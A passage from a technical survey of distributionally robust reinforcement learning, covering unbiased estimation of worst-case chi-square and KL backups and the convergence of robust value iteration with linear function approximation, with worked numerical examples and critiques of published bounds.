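3. Compute the plug-in estimate $\hat\sigma$ from all of them, from the first half and from the second half, and form $\Delta_N = \hat\sigma_{\text{all}} - \tfrac12 \hat\sigma_{\text{first}} - \tfrac12 \hat\sigma_{\text{second}}$.
4. Use the target $r + \gamma\,\big(v(s'_1) + \Delta_N / b_N\big)$, where $s'_1$ is the first next state drawn.

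On average, $\Delta_N$ is the change in the plug-in estimate when the number of samples doubles from $2^N$ to $2^{N+1}$. In the example, these changes are $-0.28$, $-0.20$, $-0.18$ and so on. Dividing by $b_N$ compensates for how rarely each level is drawn, so the average target includes the full sum of changes, which brings it from 9 to exactly the true worst case.

The expected number of draws is $2\beta/(2\beta-1)$, which is finite only for $\beta$ above 0.5. With $\beta = 0.6$ it is 6, but about one backup in 10,000 needs at least 2,048 draws, with no upper limit. A larger $\beta$ makes large batches rarer but divides their corrections by smaller probabilities, and in the example the variance becomes infinite once $\beta$ reaches 0.75. Capping $N$ limits the number of draws but leaves the estimate with the bias of the largest permitted batch.

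Liang and colleagues tested the method on Cliffwalking, a grid where wind pushes the agent around near water. The method's estimates stayed far from the true robust value and converged slowly, while their own method converged about as fast as one that first estimates the whole transition model. The comparison used 100 random seeds and the same step sizes for the main value update.

### Tracking the moments on separate time scales

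That competing method works from a single trajectory. Its idea is to spread the estimation of the expectation over many visits to the same pair, and to take the root of the running average instead of the root of a sample. For the chi-square ball, the learner stores four numbers for each state-action pair: estimates $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ of $\mathbb{E}[(\tau-v)_+^2]$ and $\mathbb{E}[(\tau-v)_+]$, the dual variable $\tau$, and the action value $Q$. After each transition it updates

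$$\begin{aligned}
Z_1 &\leftarrow (1-\zeta_1) Z_1 + \zeta_1\,(\tau - v(s'))_+^2, \\
Z_2 &\leftarrow (1-\zeta_1) Z_2 + \zeta_1\,(\tau - v(s'))_+, \\
\tau &\leftarrow \tau + \zeta_2\,\big(1 - c\,Z_2/\sqrt{Z_1}\big), \\
Q &\leftarrow (1-\zeta_3) Q + \zeta_3\,\big(r + \gamma(\tau - c\sqrt{Z_1})\big).
\end{aligned}$$

The step sizes shrink at different rates, so eventually the moments change fastest, the dual variable more slowly and the action value slowest. The slower quantities are then almost constant while a faster one adjusts. In the example the updates settle at $Z_1 = 99$, $Z_2 \approx 9.49$ and $\tau \approx 18.49$, which gives $18.49 - 1.049 \times 9.95 \approx 8.05$. Liang and colleagues' distance has an extra factor of one half, so their radius of 0.05 corresponds to a chi-square radius of 0.1 here.

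They prove that the estimates converge to the optimal robust values, but give no rate. *Accelerated Multi-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2024) derives a rate of about $1/t$ for an accelerated variant if the dual objective is strongly curved. In the example, its curvature at the optimum is only about 0.01. This flatness slows the search for $\tau$, but it also means that errors in $\tau$ have little effect on the target. Using 15 instead of 18.49 lowers the target by less than 0.1.

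The proof relies on the moments eventually taking larger steps than the dual variable, which can take many updates. In the Cliffwalking runs, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the step sizes were $\zeta_1 = 1/(1+0.1\,t^{0.6})$ for the moments and $\zeta_2 = 1/(1+0.01\,t^{0.8})$ for the dual variable, so the dual variable took larger steps for the first 100,000 of the 3 million updates. This doesn't affect the limit, but a run of fewer than 100,000 updates with the same settings would end before the moments took the larger steps.

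The update for $\tau$ is also undefined when $\tau$ is at or below every possible next value, because $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ both tend to 0 and the update uses the ratio $Z_2/\sqrt{Z_1}$. The published algorithm starts every table at zero, so its first update divides zero by zero unless the code handles that case separately. Mandal and colleagues point out that the slope of the dual objective jumps at the lowest next value, from 1 to $1 - c\sqrt{p_{\min}}$ (0.67 in the example), where $p_{\min}$ is the probability of that value. The convergence proof assumes a smoothness that such a jump can violate. If the next state is deterministic, the jump is at the optimum, so the method converges towards a point where its gradient is undefined.

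The Cliffwalking policies took longer routes away from the water as the radius grew, and they did better in stronger wind. They also beat ordinary Q-learning in the wind they had all trained in. If Q-learning had found the optimal policy for that wind, no other policy could have earned a higher discounted return there. Either Q-learning had not converged or the plotted return differs from the discounted one, so part of the measured advantage may not come from robustness.

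Storing moments for each state-action pair requires visiting each pair repeatedly. Liang and colleagues' neural version drops the separate time scale for the moments and uses networks only for $Q$ and the dual variable. They acknowledge that the dual variable may then be biased, but argue that this bias can only lower the target. Their argument holds if the expectation under the root is accurate, but not if a single sample replaces it.

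### Rewriting the backup so that one transition is enough

Mandal and colleagues remove the root before any sampling takes place. For any $z \ge 0$,

$$\sqrt{z} = \inf_{u>0} \Big\{ \frac{z}{2u} + \frac{u}{2} \Big\},$$

and for positive $z$ the minimum is at $u = \sqrt{z}$. Substituting this into the chi-square dual gives

$$\sigma(v) = \sup_{\tau,\; u>0} \Big\{ \tau - \frac{c}{2}\Big( \frac{\mathbb{E}_p[(\tau-v)_+^2]}{u} + u \Big) \Big\}.$$

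The expectation now enters linearly. For fixed $\tau$ and $u$, one next state $s'$ therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the whole expression. With $x = (\tau - v(s'))_+$, the objective for one transition and its two gradients are

$$\hat\varphi = \tau - \frac{c}{2}\Big(\frac{x^2}{u} + u\Big), \qquad \frac{\partial \hat\varphi}{\partial \tau} = 1 - c\,\frac{x}{u}, \qquad \frac{\partial \hat\varphi}{\partial u} = \frac{c}{2}\Big(\frac{x^2}{u^2} - 1\Big).$$

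In the example, the best values are $\tau \approx 18.49$ and $u \approx 9.95$. A next state with value 10 then gives an estimate of 9.47, and one with value 0 gives $-4.74$. Their weighted average is $0.9 \times 9.47 - 0.1 \times 4.74 \approx 8.05$, as required.

An estimate of $-4.74$ has to be kept even though no value in the task is below 0, because clipping it to 0 would raise the average to 8.53. Huber loss, which many deep Q-learning programs use to limit the influence of outliers, has a similar effect. If it switches from squared to absolute error at 1, the fitted value in the example is 9.36. Mandal and colleagues use Huber regression in their neural experiment, where scaling the rewards by 0.01 probably keeps this distortion small. The estimates are also noisier than ordinary ones, with a standard deviation of about 4.3 instead of 3.

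Small values of $u$ make the gradients explode, so the method imposes a floor $u \ge \ell$. This lowers the computed worst case by at most $c\ell/2$. For $\ell = 0.1$ the reduction is at most about 0.05, and in the example the floor has no effect because the best $u$ is far above it. A smaller floor reduces this bias, but the bound on the gradients grows like $1/\ell^2$. In a small grid task with a known exact answer, floors of 0.1 and 0.3 gave smaller final errors than a floor of 1.

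The learner needs values of $\tau$ and $u$ for every state-action pair, so it represents them as functions. Mandal and colleagues set $\tau = \psi^\top \nu$ and $u = \ell + \chi^\top \Theta \chi$, where $\psi$ and $\chi$ are feature vectors of the pair and the matrix $\Theta$ is positive semidefinite, which keeps $u$ from falling below the floor $\ell$. The gradient for $\nu$ is the $\tau$-gradient above times $\psi$, and the gradient for $\Theta$ is the $u$-gradient times $\chi\chi^\top$. The objective is jointly concave in $\nu$ and $\Theta$, so it has no poor local optima. The algorithm fits both functions against a frozen target, then holds them fixed while it fits $Q$ on further transitions. The procedure has a finite-time error bound when the features are linear.

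The neural experiment used a pendulum whose motor reversed each nonzero command with probability 0.1 during training. These reversals make the next state random, so the chi-square ball has an effect here. The ball's radius was 0.25, so it includes reversal probabilities up to 0.25. At a reversal probability of 0.25, the robust agents outscored their non-robust counterparts by about 129 points of raw return with linear functions for $\tau$ and $u$ on top of a frozen network, and by about 125 with separate networks. Both 95% confidence intervals, over ten seeds, lie well above zero. But each test used a constant reversal probability, whereas a worst-case adversary could reverse commands more often in the states where reversals lower the return most.

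The same device works for KL. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, use a dual with two variables that covers a whole family of divergences:

$$\sigma(v) = \sup_{\eta > 0,\; \nu} \Big\{ \nu - \eta\rho - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_p\Big[\phi^*\Big(\frac{\nu - v}{\eta}\Big)\Big] \Big\}.$$

Here $\nu$ is a number for each state-action pair, and $\phi^*$ is a function determined by the divergence. The per-transition loss printed in the paper has a sign error in $\nu$ that would let the loss fall without limit. For KL, $\phi^*(y) = e^y - 1$. With a KL radius of 0.05, the best values in the example are $\eta \approx 11.7$ and $\nu \approx 8.52$. The two possible estimates are about 9.3 and $-4.6$, and their expected value is the true worst case of 7.93. For chi-square, substituting $\tau = \nu + 2\eta$ and $u = 2c\eta$ turns this formula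 into Mandal and colleagues' objective, so the two approaches estimate the same quantity.

### One dual function for all state-action pairs

Fitting the dual variables as functions rests on an exchange of supremum and expectation. Let $f((s,a),\eta)$ be the dual objective at one pair and $D$ the distribution of pairs in the data. Cui and colleagues state the result for KL as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\sup_{\eta \ge 0} f\big((s,a),\eta\big)\Big] = \sup_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[f\big((s,a),g(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

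The equality is exact if $\mathcal{G}$ contains every integrable function with values in the permitted range, because a function can then take the best $\eta$ at each pair independently of the others. For KL, this range runs from 0 to the largest possible value divided by the radius.

A neural network with a fixed number of parameters cannot represent every such function. Suppose the network cannot distinguish the example's state-action pair from another pair that always leads to the state worth 10, so it outputs the chi-square values $\tau = 18.49$ and $u = 9.95$ for both. The second pair's target is then 9.47 instead of 10. If the expectations are exact, restricting the functions can make the average target too low but never too high.

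With a finite dataset, too much flexibility causes the opposite error. If each pair appears once, an unrestricted function can fit $\tau$ and $u$ to each observed next state, and the backup returns that state's value. The average is 9 again, and the robustness is gone. Ghosh and colleagues' error bound includes both effects. With $n$ transitions and a failure probability of $\delta$, the average error over the data distribution is of order

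$$B\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal{F}||\mathcal{G}|/\delta)}{n}} + \varepsilon^{\text{dual}},$$

where $|\mathcal{F}|$ and $|\mathcal{G}|$ count the candidate value and dual functions, $B$ bounds the loss on one transition, and $\varepsilon^{\text{dual}}$ is the shortfall from restricting the dual functions. They regard the assumption of a small $\varepsilon^{\text{dual}}$ as mild because large networks can approximate any integrable function. But a larger network also increases the other term. The bound is an average as well, so it says little about rare states whose values matter most in the worst case.

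Exchanging the supremum and expectation does not remove the square root. A program that learns a function for $\tau$ but takes the root separately for each next state maximises $\tau - c\,\mathbb{E}_p[(\tau-v)_+]$. In the example, the maximum is 8.95, at $\tau = 10$. This is the conditional value at risk over the worst 95% of next-state values, a far milder criterion than the chi-square ball. Training can converge smoothly and produce a supposedly robust value without optimising the stated objective.

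Total variation avoids this problem because its dual is linear in $p$ once $\tau$ is fixed. With $\rho = 0.1$, $\tau = 10$ and a known minimum of 0, the two possible estimates are 9 and $-1$, and their expected value is the correct 8.0. Learning a function for $\tau$ is therefore enough if the learner can find the lowest value over all states.

### Sampling next states from a learned model

Cui and colleagues fit a variational autoencoder, a generative network, to their dataset. For each backup, they draw $m$ next states from it and average over them inside the logarithm of the KL dual. This provides the repeated samples that the dataset lacks, and increasing $m$ reduces the sampling bias, as it would with a simulator.

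As $m$ grows, however, the estimate converges to the worst case around the learned model. If the network generates the bad outcome with probability 0.05 instead of 0.1, the chi-square worst case of the example rises from 8.05 to 8.81. If it never generates that outcome, the worst case is 10. If it generates the outcome too often, with probability 0.15, the worst case falls to 7.37. Generative networks can also blend separate outcomes. A network that always produced one intermediate state worth 9 would match the nominal mean, but the adversary would have nothing to reweight.

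A low average prediction error is therefore weak evidence that the backup is accurate. A more relevant test is to compare how often low-value next states appear in the generated samples and in held-out data. When failures are rare, even a large dataset may contain too few of them to tell whether the two frequencies match.

### Sets designed for unbiased estimates

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Actor-Critic for Robust Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, choose the uncertainty set to fit the samples. For their double-sampling set, the simulator draws $m$ next states from the same pair, and the adversary reweights them within a distance $\delta$ of equal weights. The set is defined as whatever distributions this procedure can produce, so the estimate is unbiased by construction. For $m = 2$, the target is

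$$r + \gamma\Big( \tfrac12\big(v(s'_1)+v(s'_2)\big) - \delta\,\big|v(s'_1) - v(s'_2)\big| \Big).$$

In the example, the expression in brackets averages $9 - 1.8\,\delta$, which is 8.72 when $\delta = 0.158$. This is the correct value for this set, although the same number was a biased two-sample estimate of the chi-square backup.

The number of draws limits how much protection the set can offer. With two draws, $\delta$ is at most one half. At that radius the adversary always takes the worse draw and the average is 8.1, so no radius reaches the 8.05 of the chi-square ball. In general, $m$ draws can make an outcome at most $m$ times as likely as it is under the nominal model, so two draws can at most double the frequency of a rare failure. Zhou and colleagues use $m = 2$ in their experiments to save computation. In a deterministic simulator the two draws coincide and the penalty is zero, so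 the dynamics need added noise before this set has any effect.

Their other uncertainty set uses an integral probability metric matched to a linear critic, which gives the penalty on the critic's weights derived in section 2. The target is $r + \gamma\,v(s') - \gamma\rho\,\|w\|$, where $w$ contains all the critic's weights except that of the constant feature. The penalty does not depend on the next state, so one sampled next state is enough. Zhou and colleagues show that the formula is exact for a small radius if every state has positive probability after every action, but this condition rarely holds for a robot.

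The penalty doesn't depend on the state or the action either, so in a continuing task it has no effect on the policy. Subtracting the constant $\gamma\rho\|w\|/(1-\gamma)$ from all the ordinary critic's values solves the penalised equation with the same weights $w$, since only the coefficient of the constant feature has to change. The differences between action values stay the same, so an actor that learns from them receives the same signal as in ordinary training and doesn't become more cautious.

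This equivalence can fail when episodes end or when the radius varies between actions. It can also fail with neural networks if the penalty's gradient changes the weights during training, but that is an effect of regularisation, not of the stated uncertainty set. The constant matters in constrained problems, such as those in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, because the learner compares a policy's worst-case cost with a fixed limit.

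### Matching the estimator to the data

When a simulator can be reset, the first check is to draw the same state-action pair several times. If the next states never differ, a chi-square or KL ball has no effect, whichever estimator is used. If they do differ and the simulator is fast, a plug-in estimate from many draws is the simplest choice, and doubling the number of draws at a few pairs shows how much bias remains. The double-sampling set needs fewer draws, but it is suitable only if a limit of $m$ times the nominal frequency covers the failures of interest. Multilevel Monte Carlo suits small problems where an unbiased target matters more than a predictable number of draws.

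When the data come from a single trajectory, the one-transition objectives are the best general choice for chi-square and KL sets, because they need neither resets nor repeated visits. Moment tracking is an alternative when the states fit in a table. Contamination and total variation sets need no special treatment of the expectation if the lowest value is known.

The one-transition objectives also work with a fixed dataset, but the learner sees the same transitions repeatedly and can memorise them. Some of the data should be held out to detect this. For any choice of $\tau$ and $u$, the expected one-transition objective is at most the true worst case, so its average on held-out data estimates a lower bound on the average backup. A training average far above the held-out one means that the dual functions have fitted individual next states. The difference is easy to see. For example, if the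 functions have memorised an outcome with value 10 with a floor of 0.1, a held-out outcome with value 0 at a similar pair scores around $-500$. A generative model is worth the extra modelling error mainly when the backup needs many samples per pair and the dataset contains enough bad outcomes to check their frequency.

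## Keeping worst-case value learning from diverging

Worst-case value learning can diverge even if every backup is exact. The learner fits a function to its worst-case targets, computes new targets from the fitted function, and repeats, so fitting errors can grow from one round to the next.

### How fitting can undo a contraction

Consider a fixed policy $\pi$, and let $T^\pi$ be the robust Bellman operator with the policy's action in place of the maximum over actions. A linear critic gives each state the value $V_w(s) = \phi(s)^\top w$, where $\phi(s)$ lists the state's features and $w$ holds the weights. The backup $T^\pi V_w$ is usually not a weighted sum of the same features, so the learner replaces it with the closest function that is. If $d(s)$ is the share of the data that comes from state $s$, the closest function to $f$ minimises

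$$\sum_s d(s)\,\big(f(s) - \phi(s)^\top w\big)^2.$$

Let $\Phi$ be the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors, and $D$ the diagonal matrix of the shares $d(s)$. The solution is the projection $\Pi f$, with $\Pi = \Phi(\Phi^\top D \Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top D$. The projected robust Bellman operator is $\Pi T^\pi$, and the learner tries to solve $V = \Pi T^\pi V$.

$T^\pi$ is a contraction in the maximum norm. $\Pi$ is an orthogonal projection under the weighted Euclidean norm $\|f\|_d = \sqrt{\sum_s d(s) f(s)^2}$, so it never increases that norm. But $\Pi$ can increase the maximum norm and $T^\pi$ can increase distances in the weighted norm, so the combined operator may not be a contraction in either norm.

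This can happen with only two states. A single feature equals 1 in state A and 2 in state B, so the critic's values are $w$ and $2w$. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is $w = 0$. From either state, the nominal model moves to A or B with probability 0.5 each, and the uncertainty set allows the probability of B to range from 0.1 to 0.9. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a starting weight of $w = -1$, the values are $-1$ and $-2$. The adversary moves to B with probability 0.9, so the backup of either state is $0.99 \times (-1.9) \approx -1.88$. The least-squares fit to these two targets is $w \approx -1.13$, which gives values of $-1.13$ and $-2.26$. The exact backup reduced the largest error from 2 to 1.88, but the fit raised it to 2.26.

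Every further round multiplies $w$ by 1.129, so $w$ is about $-424$ after 50 rounds. Ordinary policy evaluation on the same data multiplies $w$ by 0.891 each round, so it converges. The robust version also converges if the critic starts with a positive $w$, because the adversary then prefers A. Only underestimates grow, because the adversary directs the agent towards the state whose value the critic underestimates most.

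### A condition that restores the contraction

Tamar and colleagues rule out such growth by limiting how far the worst-case dynamics may depart from the data. Let $\hat P(s' \mid s)$ be the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ in the process that generated the data, and let $d$ be the long-run distribution of that process. Their condition is that some $\beta$ below 1 satisfies

$$\gamma\, P(s' \mid s, \pi(s)) \le \beta\, \hat P(s' \mid s)$$

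for every model $P$ in the uncertainty set and every pair of states.

To see why this is enough, let $y$ and $z$ be two value functions and take a state $s$ where $(T^\pi y)(s) \ge (T^\pi z)(s)$. Let $P$ be the worst dynamics for $z$ in that state. The adversary could also use $P$ against $y$, so the worst case for $y$ is no higher than its expectation under $P$. Subtracting the two backups cancels the reward and gives

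$$0 \le (T^\pi y)(s) - (T^\pi z)(s) \le \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_P[y(s') - z(s')] \le \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[|y(s') - z(s')|\big].$$

The same bound holds with $y$ and $z$ exchanged. Squaring it and averaging over $d$ gives

$$\|T^\pi y - T^\pi z\|_d^2 \le \beta^2 \sum_s d(s)\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[(y(s') - z(s'))^2 \mid s\big] = \beta^2\, \|y - z\|_d^2.$$

The inequality holds because a squared mean is at most the mean of the squares. The equality holds because another step of $\hat P$ leaves its long-run distribution unchanged. $T^\pi$ is therefore a contraction in the weighted norm. The projection cannot increase that norm, so $\Pi T^\pi$ is also a contraction and has exactly one fixed point.

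Robust projected value iteration finds this point by repeated regression. Given a trajectory with features $\phi_t$ and rewards $r_t$, let $\sigma_t(V)$ be the lowest expected next value over the uncertainty set at step $t$. The update is

$$w_{k+1} = \Big(\sum_t \phi_t \phi_t^\top\Big)^{-1} \sum_t \phi_t\,\big(r_t + \gamma\, \sigma_t(V_{w_k})\big).$$

This is ordinary least squares on worst-case targets. Without uncertainty, the fixed-point equation is linear and one matrix inversion solves it. The minimum in $\sigma_t$ makes it nonlinear, so the robust version has to iterate, but it computes the inverse only once. To improve the policy, Tamar and colleagues fit action values the same way, act greedily on them and evaluate the new policy from the same data.

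This strict condition allows no transition to be more than $1/\gamma$ times as likely as in the data. Suppose two next states each have a nominal probability of 0.5, and the uncertain range is 0.4 to 0.6. The largest ratio is $0.6/0.5 = 1.2$, so $\beta = 1.2\gamma$, and the guarantee requires $\gamma$ below about 0.83. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the upper end of the range can be at most about 0.505. The chi-square ball of radius 0.1 in the running example nearly doubles the probability of the bad state, which would require $\gamma$ below about 0.51. Contamination and total variation sets allow transitions that never occur in the data, so they violate the condition at any discount factor.

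The iteration can converge even when the condition is violated. In the two-state example with $\gamma = 0.99$, $w$ grows only if the probability of B can exceed about 0.68, well above the 0.505 that the condition allows. When the condition is barely met, it also guarantees little accuracy. The fixed point's error is at most $1/(1-\beta)$ times that of the best fit to the true robust values, and this factor is 25 for the range of 0.4 to 0.6 with $\gamma = 0.8$.

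Storing exact values for the few states that violate the condition does not guarantee convergence. Tamar and colleagues constructed a counterexample in which the condition fails at a single state, whose value is stored exactly, and the iteration can still diverge. The stored value depends on the fitted values of the states that follow, so it passes on their errors.

### Terminal states and the option-pricing test

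Transitions into a terminal state need not satisfy the condition. The value of a terminal state is fixed at 0, so two value functions never differ there, and the adversary can make such a transition more likely without amplifying any error. This helps in tasks where a failure, such as a fall, ends the episode. If the uncertainty set allows only falls to become more likely, the condition holds with $\beta = \gamma$ for a policy evaluated on its own data.

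In optimal stopping problems, the agent decides only when to stop, and stopping always leads to a terminal state. If the condition holds for the policy that never stops, it holds for every policy, so one set of trajectories from the never-stopping policy can be used to evaluate them all.

Tamar and colleagues used this to price an American put option, which gives its owner the right to sell an asset at an agreed price at any time up to a deadline. In their model, the asset's price rises or falls by a fixed factor at each step, with an unknown probability of rising. They estimated this probability and its confidence interval from a limited number of price histories. The robust agent used the interval as its uncertainty set, and the nominal agent used the point estimate. Both approximated the value of waiting with radial basis functions, which are smooth bumps spread over price and time.

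The test used new price histories from the true model and averaged the payoff percentiles over 200 repetitions. The robust policy earned more in the low percentiles and less in the high ones, and the effect was stronger with wider intervals and less data. These percentiles show how payoffs vary by chance under one true model, not the worst case over the interval, so they are evidence that the robust policy is more cautious, not that its worst-case return is better.

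The convergence guarantee for this method also depends on the amount of data. If 50 of 100 observed moves are rises, the exact 95% confidence interval for the probability of a rise runs from about 0.40 to 0.60, and the guarantee holds for that range only if $\gamma$ is below 0.83, as before. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the interval would be narrow enough only after about 38,000 observed moves, and by then the robust and nominal policies would hardly differ.

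### Approximators that only average

Averagers avoid the problem. An averager predicts each state's value as a weighted average of the targets at other states, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. Nearest-neighbour prediction, grouping states into cells and interpolating on a grid all work this way. The average can't change by more than the largest change in a target, so an averager never increases distances in the maximum norm. Combining it with $T^\pi$ therefore gives a contraction with factor $\gamma$ for any uncertainty set.

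In the two-state example, both targets are $-1.88$ after the first round, and any averager would predict $-1.88$ in both states. The least-squares fit predicted $-2.26$ in B because its single feature forces B's value to be twice A's. This extrapolation causes the instability, but it also lets linear critics and neural networks generalise from limited data. An averager needs stored points near every state that matters, which is impractical for a robot with 17 sensors.

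### Attempts to relax the condition

Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, removed the requirement that the learner know the uncertainty set. They describe the set as a ball of possible deviations around the nominal probabilities. The learner doesn't know these probabilities, so it can't tell which deviations would make some of them negative, and it uses the whole ball. Let $b$ be the largest distance, in summed absolute differences, from a deviation in the ball to the nearest permissible one. An average with some negative weights can amplify differences between value estimates by up to $1+b$, so the proof of convergence needs $\gamma(1+b) < 1$ even when the values are stored in a table.

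At $\gamma = 0.99$, this means $b$ must be below about 0.01. For a deterministic transition with two possible next states, the ball can then shift only about 0.005 of the probability. The accuracy guarantee is also weak near the limit, because the relative error can be as large as $\gamma b/(1 - \gamma(1+b))$, which is 82% for $\gamma = 0.9$ and $b = 0.05$.

The enlarged ball has a further drawback if it is the same for every state-action pair. The robust term then adds the same number to every backup, so the optimal policy on a continuing task is the same as the non-robust one. Under an assumption similar to that of Tamar and colleagues, Roy and colleagues prove that linear methods converge for large state spaces. Their gradient methods for smooth nonlinear critics converge to a local minimum of a projected Bellman error.

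The integral-probability-metric sets of the previous sections lead to a limit on the radius. Mandal, Murthy and Srikant (2025), in *Convergence of Distributionally Robust Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, criticise the natural actor-critic analysis of Zhou and colleagues for needing a small discount factor. The origin of such a restriction is easy to see from the target $r + \gamma v(s') - \gamma\rho\|w\|$. Let $\mu$ be the smallest eigenvalue of $\Phi^\top D\Phi$. Two critics at distance $x$ in the weighted norm have weights at most $x/\sqrt{\mu}$ apart, so their penalties differ by at most $\gamma\rho x/\sqrt{\mu}$. If the data come from the policy under evaluation, the operator is a contraction when

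$$\gamma\Big(1 + \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\mu}}\Big) < 1, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \rho < \sqrt{\mu}\;\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the radius has to stay below about $0.01\sqrt{\mu}$. On a continuing task, however, this limit is an artifact of the proof. If the critic includes a constant feature, the penalty on such a task shifts every value equally, so it affects neither the policy nor convergence at any radius.

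Wang and Zou keep the contamination set and change the algorithm. Instead of repeating the projected backup, their robust TDC method (temporal-difference learning with gradient correction) minimises the squared distance between the two sides of the fixed-point equation,

$$J(w) = \big\|\Pi \hat T^\pi V_w - V_w\big\|_d^2.$$

Here $\hat T^\pi$ replaces the minimum over states in the contamination backup with a smooth approximation. Wang and Zou work with costs, but for rewards the smooth minimum is $m(w) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\sum_s e^{-\kappa V_w(s)}$, which approaches the true minimum as $\kappa$ grows. For $n$ states, smoothing moves the exact fixed point by at most $\gamma R \log n/((1-\gamma)\kappa)$. With 16 states, $\gamma = 0.99$, $R = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 100$, this bound is about 0.27.

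The gradient of $J$ multiplies two expectations over the next state, so a single transition would give a biased estimate. A second weight vector $\omega$ therefore tracks one of them. With the temporal-difference error $\delta = r + \gamma(1-R)V_w(s') + \gamma R\, m(w) - V_w(s)$, the updates are

$$\begin{aligned}
w &\leftarrow w + \alpha\Big(\delta\,\phi(s) - \gamma\big[(1-R)\,\phi(s') + R\,\nabla m(w)\big]\,\phi(s)^\top\omega\Big), \\
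\omega &\leftarrow \omega + \alpha'\big(\delta - \phi(s)^\top\omega\big)\,\phi(s).
\end{aligned}$$

After each update, the method also projects both weight vectors back into a bounded region. With suitable step sizes, the expected squared gradient at a randomly chosen iterate is of order $\log T/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps, with no condition on $\gamma$. However, each update sums over all states to compute $m(w)$, so the method is limited to problems where this sum is feasible.

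The guarantee covers only a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, which can be far from the robust values. The two-state example corresponds to a contamination set with $R = 0.8$. If every reward is $-1$ instead of 0, the true worst-case value is $-100$ in both states and the best fit is $w = -60$. But the projected equation has no solution, because the projected backup of every $w$ is lower than $w$. The loss is smallest near $w = 0$, so a gradient method stops with values near 0. With a reward of $+1$, the equation has two solutions, one positive and one negative.

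Wang and Zou tested robust and ordinary TDC on FrozenLake, a grid of 16 states. They trained each method 30 times on perturbed dynamics and measured $\|\nabla J\|^2$ on the unperturbed task. The robust method converged faster, and the ordinary one could diverge when the mismatch between training and test dynamics was large. This measure favours the robust method because $J$ is the loss that method minimises. A small gradient also does not show that the fitted values are accurate.

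### Freezing the target

Mandal and colleagues prove a bound for linear Q-learning at every discount factor below 1. In the first version of their paper, from October 2025, the algorithm evaluates a fixed policy under total variation and Wasserstein sets, and needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ transitions for a value error of $\varepsilon$. In the version titled *Convergence of Distributionally Robust Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, it learns optimal action values under total variation from on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ transitions, using a smoothed dual objective. In the current version, it learns them under chi-square sets from on the order of $\varepsilon^{-6}$ transitions, using the one-transition objective with the dual variable $\tau$ and the scale $u$ from the previous section.

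The current algorithm divides a single trajectory into $T$ blocks. At the start of a block, it freezes a copy of the action values and clips them to the range from $-1/(1-\gamma)$ to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which contains every possible return when rewards lie between $-1$ and 1. Each block then has two stages:

1. For $N$ transitions, the learner fits the functions for $\tau$ and $u$ to the frozen values by stochastic gradient ascent. It keeps the average of their parameters over the stage.
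2. For the next $K$ transitions, it holds these averages fixed and fits new weights for $Q$ to the resulting worst-case targets, starting from zero and with decreasing step sizes. The final weights define the frozen copy for the next block.

Within a block the targets do not depend on the weights being fitted, so an error in the new weights cannot feed back into them. Stage 1 is a concave problem and stage 2 is a linear regression with one solution. Between blocks, the proof compares the new values $\hat Q_{t+1}$ with the exact robust backup $T\hat Q_t$ of the old ones. If they differ by at most $e$ at any state-action pair, then

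$$\|\hat Q_{t+1} - Q^*\|_\infty \le e + \|T\hat Q_t - TQ^*\|_\infty \le e + \gamma\,\|\hat Q_t - Q^*\|_\infty.$$

This step works because the exact operator is a contraction and the projection enters the inequality only through $e$. Applying the inequality repeatedly bounds the final error by $e/(1-\gamma)$ plus a remainder that is multiplied by $\gamma$ in every block.

Freezing does not make the projected operator a contraction. If stage 2 runs to convergence with exact targets and no clipping, each block performs one step of robust projected value iteration, and the two-state example with zero rewards still diverges. Clipping to $[-100, 100]$ stops the growth, but the values settle at about $-57$ in A and $-100$ in B instead of 0, so the theorem still applies but with a large $e$.

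### The error bound term by term

The bound for the chi-square version is

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat Q_T - Q^*\|_\infty \le \gamma^T \|\hat Q_0 - Q^*\|_\infty + \frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}\Big\{ \varepsilon_Q + \frac{\gamma}{\mu}\Big[\varepsilon_{\text{var}} + \mathcal{E}_\tau + \frac{c}{2}\Big(\mathcal{E}_u + \frac{\mathcal{E}_u^2}{\ell}\Big) + \frac{c\,\ell}{2}\Big] + \mathcal{E}_Q \Big\},$$

where $\ell$ is the floor on $u$, $c = \sqrt{1+\rho}$ for a chi-square radius of $\rho$, and $\mu$ is again the smallest eigenvalue of $\Phi^\top D \Phi$, now with state-action features.

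| Term | Source of the error | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma^T\|\hat Q_0 - Q^*\|_\infty$ | Initial values | More blocks |
| $\varepsilon_Q$, of order $1/(\ell\sqrt{K})$ | Noise in fitting $Q$ | Longer stage 2 |
| $\varepsilon_{\text{var}}$, of order $1/(\ell^2\sqrt{N})$ | Noise in fitting $\tau$ and $u$ | Longer stage 1 |
| $\mathcal{E}_\tau$, $\mathcal{E}_u$ | Functions too simple for the best $\tau$ and $u$ | Richer features for them |
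| $c\,\ell/2$ | Floor on $u$ | Lower floor |
| $\mathcal{E}_Q$ | Backups that the critic cannot represent | Better features for $Q$ |

The orders for the two noise terms omit logarithmic factors. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front of the braces approaches 100. Everything in the square brackets is also divided by $\mu$, which converts the average error over the data that Stage 1 controls into a bound on the weights. With features of length at most 1, $\mu$ is at most one divided by the number of features, so for 129 features the factor $\gamma/\mu$ is at least about 128. Poor coverage loosens the bound further, because $\gamma/\mu$ grows when the data rarely include some combination of features.

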